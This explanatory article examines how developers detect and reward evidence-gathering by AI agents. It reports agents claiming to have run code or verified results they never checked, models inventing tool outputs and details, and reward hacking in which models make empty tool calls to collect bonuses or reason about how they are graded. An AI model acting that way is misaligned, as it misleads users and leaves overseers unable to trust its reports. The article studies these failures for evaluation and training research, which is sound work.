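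None of the three changes explains why Vanik's ratio had fallen by mid-February. The change in default effort may not have affected his main sessions in March, because he wrote on Hacker News that he had seen the problems with effort at its maximum and adaptive thinking, a setting that lets the model decide how long to reason, switched off. He didn't say when he had chosen those settings. Another commenter pointed out that users couldn't control the effort of helper agents, so his helpers may still have used the lower default.

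The date better matches 9 February, when Anthropic launched Opus 4.6 and made adaptive thinking the default, according to Cherny. The new model might also have read less for reasons unrelated to that setting. To separate these explanations, a tester would have to run the same tasks with the old and new models and change one setting at a time.

Anthropic admits that at first neither its staff's use nor its evaluations reproduced the problems. Two unrelated experiments had made the deletion bug harder to find, one of them by suppressing it in most command-line sessions. A commenter on Hacker News said that an outside performance tracker also showed no problem. Users' logs can therefore contain signs of trouble that a company's tests miss. Anthropic has since promised to have more of its staff use the public version and to run a broader set of evaluations for every change to the agent's standing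 instructions.

Vanik's ratio did detect a large change in how his agent worked. Had he tracked it weekly, he would have seen it fall to 2.8 by 22 February, two weeks before the date he gives for the first report of a decline. But he would also have seen it fall from 21.8 to 6.3 in early February, when he was happy with the agent's work. A drop in the ratio is a reason to read some transcripts and rerun some old tasks. It can't show whether the cause is a change in the model, the settings, the tasks or how reads are recorded.

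### Claims of checks that never happened

An agent can also mislead its user by describing work it didn't do, which a ratio of reads to edits won't reveal. In April 2025, the research organisation Transluce reported that a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 often claimed to have run code when it had no tool for doing so. In one conversation, it said it had used a laptop outside ChatGPT. Comparing such claims with the tool log exposes them, as it did with the o3-mini agent that pretended to use a code interpreter.

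A more recent case with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol is harder to catch. The model changed a research draft to say that an equation had been computed and verified, although it knew this was untrue. When challenged, it found that the script had assigned the expected value to the result, and that the integral the script was supposed to calculate had never produced that value. A grader that looked only for a script and a matching number could accept the claim. It would have to read the script to find the problem.

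Some invented details are easier to check. Cherny read five transcripts that a Claude Code user had sent him and found that the agent had made up a payment service's API version, part of a commit ID and a list of software packages. A program can search the earlier tool results and the user's messages for these exact strings. If a string appears in neither, the agent may have invented it, remembered it from training or worked it out from other data, so a person still needs to check.

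Cherny found that the model had produced no reasoning on the turns where it invented details, while its answers on turns with deep reasoning were correct. The sessions had used high effort, so he suspected that adaptive thinking had allotted too little reasoning to the faulty turns, and he suggested switching it off. The user did, but soon reported similarly poor results, including an answer the agent had given without doing any research. Five transcripts are too few to establish the cause, but they show why a grader should examine individual turns. The average amount of reasoning over a session can look normal even if the agent did none just before a false claim.

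To estimate how often a new model will misbehave in everyday use, OpenAI tests it on past conversations before release. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) explains the method, called deployment simulation, as used on ChatGPT conversations:

1. Take a sample of conversations with the previous model, from users who allow OpenAI to use their data.
2. Replace the last reply with one from the new model.
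3. Have an automated grader label the new reply.
4. Repeat the process with the previous model and compare the two rates.

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that standard tests often use prompts that experts designed to be tricky. Deployment simulation uses ordinary requests, so it should give a better estimate of how often a problem will occur in practice.

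OpenAI tested the method's accuracy by simulating GPT-5.5 on its own past conversations. For the kinds of prohibited content it measured, the simulated rates typically differed from the real ones by a factor of 1.2, with larger errors for rarer kinds. OpenAI also uses the method to forecast misaligned behaviour in ChatGPT and in its internal use of the models. In OpenAI's separate tests on coding tasks, GPT-5.6 went beyond what the user wanted more often than GPT-5.5 did, though still rarely. That finding is about unauthorised actions, so it can't serve as a rate for false reports of checks.

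Replacing only the last reply limits what the simulation can show about such reports. Suppose GPT-5.5 ran the tests earlier in a conversation and GPT-5.6 writes the final reply. If GPT-5.6 says the tests passed, that may be true only because GPT-5.5 ran them. If GPT-5.6 had done the whole task, it might have skipped the tests and still said they passed. To find out, a tester would have to let it do the whole task.

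False reports of checks may also be rare enough for the grader's false alarms to outnumber its correct flags. OpenAI warns that its labels may be imprecise for rare behaviours, and it compares two simulations partly to cancel out errors that affect both. These errors cancel out only if the grader makes them about equally often with each model. If the new model mentions its checks more often, the grader has more true statements to mistake for false ones, so the measured rate of false reports can rise even if the model is no less honest.

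## What happens when evidence-gathering is rewarded

A developer can use a check for evidence-gathering to select transcripts, prompts or model versions, or to train the model. Selection alone can narrow an agent's behaviour, as Li and colleagues saw when nearly all their top-ranked transcripts followed one pattern. Training has a more direct effect because it uses the score to change the model itself.

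In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and a formula gives each attempt a score called the reward. Training then makes the model more likely to repeat what it did in the higher-scoring attempts.

A developer who wants more evidence-gathering can add a bonus for tool calls, either for any call or only when the final answer is also right. Suppose a right answer earns 1 and the bonus is 0.5:

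| Attempt | Bonus for any search | Bonus only with a right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Searched, right | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Didn't search, right | 1 | 1 |
| Searched, wrong | 0.5 | 0 |
| Didn't search, wrong | 0 | 0 |

If the bonus applies to any search, the agent earns something for searching even on questions it always gets wrong. That can help early in training, but it also rewards searches that don't help. The conditional bonus removes this incentive. Under both formulas, though, an agent that already knows the answer earns more if it searches anyway.

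### Why developers pay for tool calls

An agent that earns rewards only for right answers may stop using its tools, because it uses them badly at first. *Pixel Reasoner* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gave the vision model Qwen2.5-VL tools for zooming into images and picking out video frames. Before training, the model used them in 20.2% of its responses. It was right in 23.2% of those responses, compared with 49.5% of the rest.

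They first taught the model to use the operations by training it on 7,500 examples. When they then rewarded only right answers, the share of responses with a visual operation fell from about 55% to zero within 240 training steps. To prevent this, they added a bonus that applies only while the operations are rare:

```
reward = 1 if the answer is right, otherwise 0
         + 0.5 × max(0.3 − rate, 0)   if the response used an operation
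         − 0.05 × operations beyond the first
```

`rate` is the share of the model's eight attempts at the same question that used an operation. If only one attempt did, the rate is 0.125 and that attempt earns a bonus of 0.0875. If three did, the rate is 0.375, which is above 0.3, so no attempt earns a bonus. Of the published rewards described here, this one comes closest to setting a minimum share of calls that gather evidence, but its target is for the share of attempts that use a tool.

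With the bonus, use of the operations fell at first, levelled off for about 150 steps and then rose to about 80%. The bonus stops once use reaches 30%, so it can't have directly caused the later rise. It seems to have kept the model using the operations until they began to improve its answers. The trained model used them in 79% of responses on one test set and 58% on another, although the training target was the same for every question.

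Song, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *R1-Searcher*, used a temporary reward to teach language models to search. In the first stage, of 350 questions, an attempt earned 0.5 if it made at least one search and another 0.5 if it followed the required format, regardless of its answer. In the second stage, of 8,148 questions, they dropped the search reward and scored the answer by its overlap with the correct one. When they skipped the first stage, their Llama model answered every question without searching.

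After both stages, the Llama model answered 74.6% of the HotpotQA test questions correctly, compared with 39.8% for the same model with a standard search set-up and no such training. Song and colleagues don't report the accuracy of a version trained without the first stage, so the contribution of the search reward is unknown. They also got the model to search more without rewarding it for searching, by including harder questions in the training data. With those questions, its average accuracy on three tests rose from 58.8% to 60.8%.

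### Does the condition help?

Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepEyes*, compared the two kinds of bonus directly. Their model, also based on Qwen2.5-VL, could zoom into parts of a large image before answering. Its reward was

```
reward = accuracy + format
         + tool bonus   if the answer is right and the model zoomed in
```

They trained one version with this formula, one with a bonus for any zoom and one with no bonus. They also trained a version that reasoned only in text.

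| Version | V* | HR-Bench 4K | HR-Bench 8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 71.2% | 68.8% | 65.3% |
| No bonus | 87.4% | 53.4% | 55.4% |
| Bonus for any zoom | 87.4% | 72.1% | 71.8% |
| Bonus only with a right answer | 90.1% | 75.1% | 72.6% |
| Text only | 88.5% | 75.4% | 60.8% |

Without a bonus, the model soon stopped zooming. With a bonus for any zoom, it kept zooming a little but never did more. With the conditional bonus, it zoomed more and gave the most accurate answers of the three, scoring 0.8 to 3 points higher than with the bonus for any zoom.

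The much larger gain over the version without a bonus is harder to interpret. On HR-Bench 4K, that version scored 53.4%, 15 points worse than before training. The text-only version scored 75.4% on the same images, slightly above the model with the conditional bonus, so a lack of zooming can't by itself explain the low score, and something else probably went wrong in that run. On the larger images of HR-Bench 8K, the model with the conditional bonus beat the text-only one by 12 points, which is better evidence that zooming helped.

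The number of zooms rose until about training step 45 and then fell, while accuracy stayed high. A tester who ranked versions of the model by how many evidence-gathering calls they made would have preferred one from the middle of training to the finished model.

### Calls that earn the bonus but gather nothing

The same research group later found that a bonus like this can fail. In *DeepEyesV2*, Hong, Zhao and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5-VL a tool for running code and added the bonus from DeepEyes. At first the model wrote code that worked. As training continued, it began writing exactly one block of code per question, usually containing only placeholder comments. Counting attempted calls would give one for every transcript, even though most of those calls did nothing.

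Hong and colleagues concluded that the model needed to learn to use the tool from examples first. They collected worked transcripts from Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, and kept only those with correct answers and error-free code. They then trained with rewards for accuracy and format alone, on questions the model could solve with tools. This avoids rewarding tool calls, but someone has to produce the transcripts and find suitable questions.

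Su and colleagues saw a similar failure in a version of their model trained without practice in recovering from mistakes. It used visual operations more often, but more and more of them failed, and it based its answers on its text reasoning instead. It earned the bonus for using an operation and the reward for the answer, even though the answer didn't depend on the operation.

| Version | V* | TallyQA | MVBench | InfographicVQA |
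|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 84.3 | 73.8 | 67.8 | 84.0 |
| No bonus | 81.1 | 71.8 | 66.4 | 80.7 |
| Bonus, no practice with mistakes | 80.1 | 69.8 | 63.6 | 78.2 |

The version with many failed operations scored lower on all four tests than the version that had stopped using operations. The two started from different training examples, so the bonus may not have caused the difference. Still, a grader who preferred the version with more calls would have picked the weaker one.

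Su and colleagues also describe a response in which the model tried to select video frames, got an error, and still reported what "the cropped video frames" showed. Song and colleagues found their model writing its own search results without having sent a query, and tightened the format rules in response. Both models invented evidence. A grader can detect this if it takes results from the tool log and checks that each call succeeded.

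A deployed model may have learned something similar. According to a passage that Jayjader quoted in a forum, apparently from OpenAI, a training bug rewarded superficial use of GPT-5.1's web tool, and the model learned to use the browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched. The passage says this made up most of the model's deceptive behaviour after release. Longterm Wiki also attributes the finding to OpenAI and dates it to December 2025. Neither source gives a rate, so the behaviour could still have been rare. An ordering rule that only required a web call before the answer would have passed these responses.

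*Proof-of-Use* (2025) calls this behaviour "tool-call hacking" and proposes a training method that ties the reward to evidence the agent actually uses. The agent has to mark each tool result as helpful or not and cite what it relies on. In one example, an agent trained by another method said it had found the information it wanted, while the agent trained with *Proof-of-Use* marked the result as unhelpful and tried another tool. The method makes transcripts easier to check, but the agent still assigns the marks itself, so the training has to test whether they are true.

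### When every extra call can pay

The bonuses in R1-Searcher and DeepEyes don't grow after the first call. Other formulas reward an agent for each further piece of evidence, so the agent may keep calling tools until it runs out of turns.

*One Policy Is Enough* (2026) reports results on chemistry questions that each came with a list of the tool calls needed to answer them. One version of the reward applied the coverage rule to calls, using only recall, the share of the listed calls that the agent made. After 100 training steps, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen-2.5 model reached 98% recall. But it made 18.33 calls per question, while the lists averaged 3.15, and about half of its calls repeated a tool it had already used. In 97% of runs, it used up its allowance of calls without giving an answer.

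Adding precision, the share of the agent's calls that were on the list, fixed this. All three rewards that combined precision with recall kept the number of calls within 0.1 of the lists' average, and the agents always finished. But calculating precision requires a list of the right calls for every question. An agent that finds a valid route not on the list loses points, which is Anthropic's objection to grading the path.

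A model judge can create the same problem without a list. In *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026), a video-editing agent got part of its reward from a judge that favoured behaviour such as inspecting the footage and reflecting on the work. After the model's thirtieth update, the process reward kept rising while the reward for the finished video fell. By the end, 44.1% of runs hit a limit before finishing, compared with 0.3% when only the result was rewarded. The agent trained with the process reward also did worse on all but one type of task.

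Some methods pay for persistence on purpose. *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (2025) lists a method called ReZero, which rewards an agent for retrying a search:

```
retry reward = 1 + γ + γ² + …   (one term per retry)
```

If γ is 0.5, the first retry earns 1 and each later retry earns half as much as the one before, so the total stays below 2 however many times the agent retries. But even a twentieth retry adds a little, unless the formula also penalizes calls.

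Agents make many unnecessary tool calls even without a reward for gathering evidence. *CARE-PO* (2026) examined 221 runs by two Qwen3.5 models on GAIA questions, all collected before the paper's own training began. A judge found that 68.0% of the calls could be removed without breaking the chain of evidence behind the answer.

### What a minimum evidence share would probably do

We found no experiment that directly rewards an agent during training for reaching a minimum evidence share, so we infer the effect from these related cases. If an agent earned a fixed bonus for reaching 60%, it would probably learn the easiest way to reach 60% and stay there, like the model that settled on one empty block of code. If the reward kept rising with the share, the agent would have a reason to keep reading until it reached the turn limit. It might also stop running tests or taking notes, since that would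 raise the share too.

The outcome could be better if the minimum were low and the bonus small, as in *Pixel Reasoner*, and if the agent had already learned to use what it read. But most of these training experiments used models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters. A larger model might learn sooner that reading is useful, or it might find an easier way to raise its share.

### Rewarding agents for not searching

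The opposite error, searching when there is no need, also requires a test, so Anthropic tested Claude's web search for both errors. The team wanted to prevent unnecessary searches without losing the model's ability to do long research when a question called for it. Finding a balance took many rounds of changes to both the prompts and the tests, and the team still adds questions as new problems appear. Anthropic describes no reward formula and gives no figures, so its account supports testing for both errors but doesn't show how much difference this makes. It does show that the problem can arise without any training, when people adjust prompts to improve a test score.

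*Synthesize and Reward* (2026) uses a training reward that encourages necessary tool calls and discourages unnecessary ones. On tasks that need tools, the agent earns more for making the required calls and loses points for extra calls beyond a small allowance. On tasks that need no tools, it gets the full reward of 1 for making no calls and 0 for making any. As written, the formula for these tasks doesn't depend on the answer, so an agent could give a wrong answer from memory and still earn the full reward.

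*HiPRAG* (2025) gives a bonus that rises with the share of steps a language model judges to be right, meaning that the agent neither made an unnecessary search nor skipped one it needed. An extra search can therefore lower the bonus, whereas it would raise the share of steps that gather evidence. The rate of unnecessary searches fell from over 27% in earlier systems to 2.3%, but the rate of skipped searches was still 29.0% in the best case. Skipped searches are the more serious error for a tester who cares about unsupported claims, so a good average over both kinds of error could be misleading.

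Someone has to decide which questions in a balanced test need a search, and that decision can go out of date. A newer model may know facts that an older one had to look up, and other facts change after training. The right decision also depends on the job. A chat assistant can say from memory who founded Apple, but a code auditor shouldn't report on `db.py` from memory, however confident it is. In an audit, a fair test case that requires no file reads would be one where the prompt already contains the file.

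### Paying for new or useful information

A developer can also withhold credit from calls that return nothing new. *AutoSearch* (2026) treats a search as invalid if it returns information the agent has already seen. *CARE-PO* penalises a repeated call twice as heavily as a new one, and also penalises the agent for needed evidence that it never obtained. Without that second penalty, the agent might do best by making no calls. A grader can detect repeated calls from the log, but it needs an answer key or a judge to identify missing evidence.

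New information can still be irrelevant, as in Soudani and colleagues' search for the actress in the wrong country. *TACO* (2026) therefore measures whether a call improved the answer. The software asks the model for an answer before and after the call and scores both:

```
value of call = score of answer after − score of answer before
```

A call that turns a wrong answer into a right one has a positive value, and a call that misleads the agent has a negative one. The method needs no model judge, but it requires extra answers from the model and a known right answer to score them against. *TACO* also reports that a model can learn to manipulate these extra answers, though the difference between two answers was harder to manipulate than a single answer.

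This measure gives no credit for checking a correct guess. The agent in the opening example guessed the flaw in `db.py` from the file name. If it had opened the file and confirmed the flaw, its answer would have been right both before and after the read, so the read would have scored zero. On an application with safe queries, the same read would have corrected a false report. A developer who trains with this measure therefore needs enough cases where the usual guess is wrong, or the agent may learn to skip reading files.

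*Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) uses fixed rules to penalise suspicious calls, such as identical commands in a row or commands that do nothing. Each step scores 0 or −1, so satisfying the rules can't add to an agent's reward. The rules were added because part of the reward depends on a model judge, which could mistake pointless reruns of a test for repeated attempts to fix a problem. *Lean4AgenticRL* says the rules largely prevent the most common tricks, but such rules can catch only patterns that somebody has thought of, and they can punish good work if they are too broad. In Sahoo and colleagues' coding runs, redundant steps were more common in the best-rated passes than in the lucky ones.

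### Stopping the reward and keeping some checks back

If a bonus is useful mainly for teaching a habit, the developer can withdraw it once the agent has learned. *R1-Searcher* stops rewarding searches after its first stage. *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2026) rewards tool use first and only accuracy afterwards. In the video-editing experiment, the researchers reduced the weight of the process reward to zero between updates 20 and 30. The agent kept its habits after the reward ended, reasoning at greater length and reflecting more often than the agent whose process reward never stopped.

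Choosing when to end the bonus is difficult. The video researchers set their schedule after an earlier run went wrong, and another team would probably need a failed run of its own to find the right point. If the bonus ends before the tool has become useful, the agent may stop using the tool, as Su and colleagues' model did when it had no bonus.

A developer can also keep some checks out of the reward and use them only to measure the result. Zheng and colleagues, for example, measured how well the areas their model zoomed into overlapped with the part of the image that contained the answer. The overlap increased during training even though the model was not rewarded for it. That is better evidence that the model had learned where to look than a rise in the number of zooms, which the reward encouraged. The measurement required images with the right area already marked.

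A team could train a code auditor on correct findings and withhold the coverage rule from training. If coverage improved too, the agent would probably have learned to open the files behind its claims. However, the team would lose a direct way to correct an agent that skips those files. It also couldn't choose the final model by its coverage score, because repeated selection would gradually turn the withheld check into a target. A large team could use one set of withheld tasks to choose between versions and a second set, opened only once, to report the result.

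Withholding the criteria may become less effective as models get better at guessing them. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) describes this as already a concern with current models, because in some of OpenAI's reinforcement learning, models increasingly reasoned about how they were being graded.
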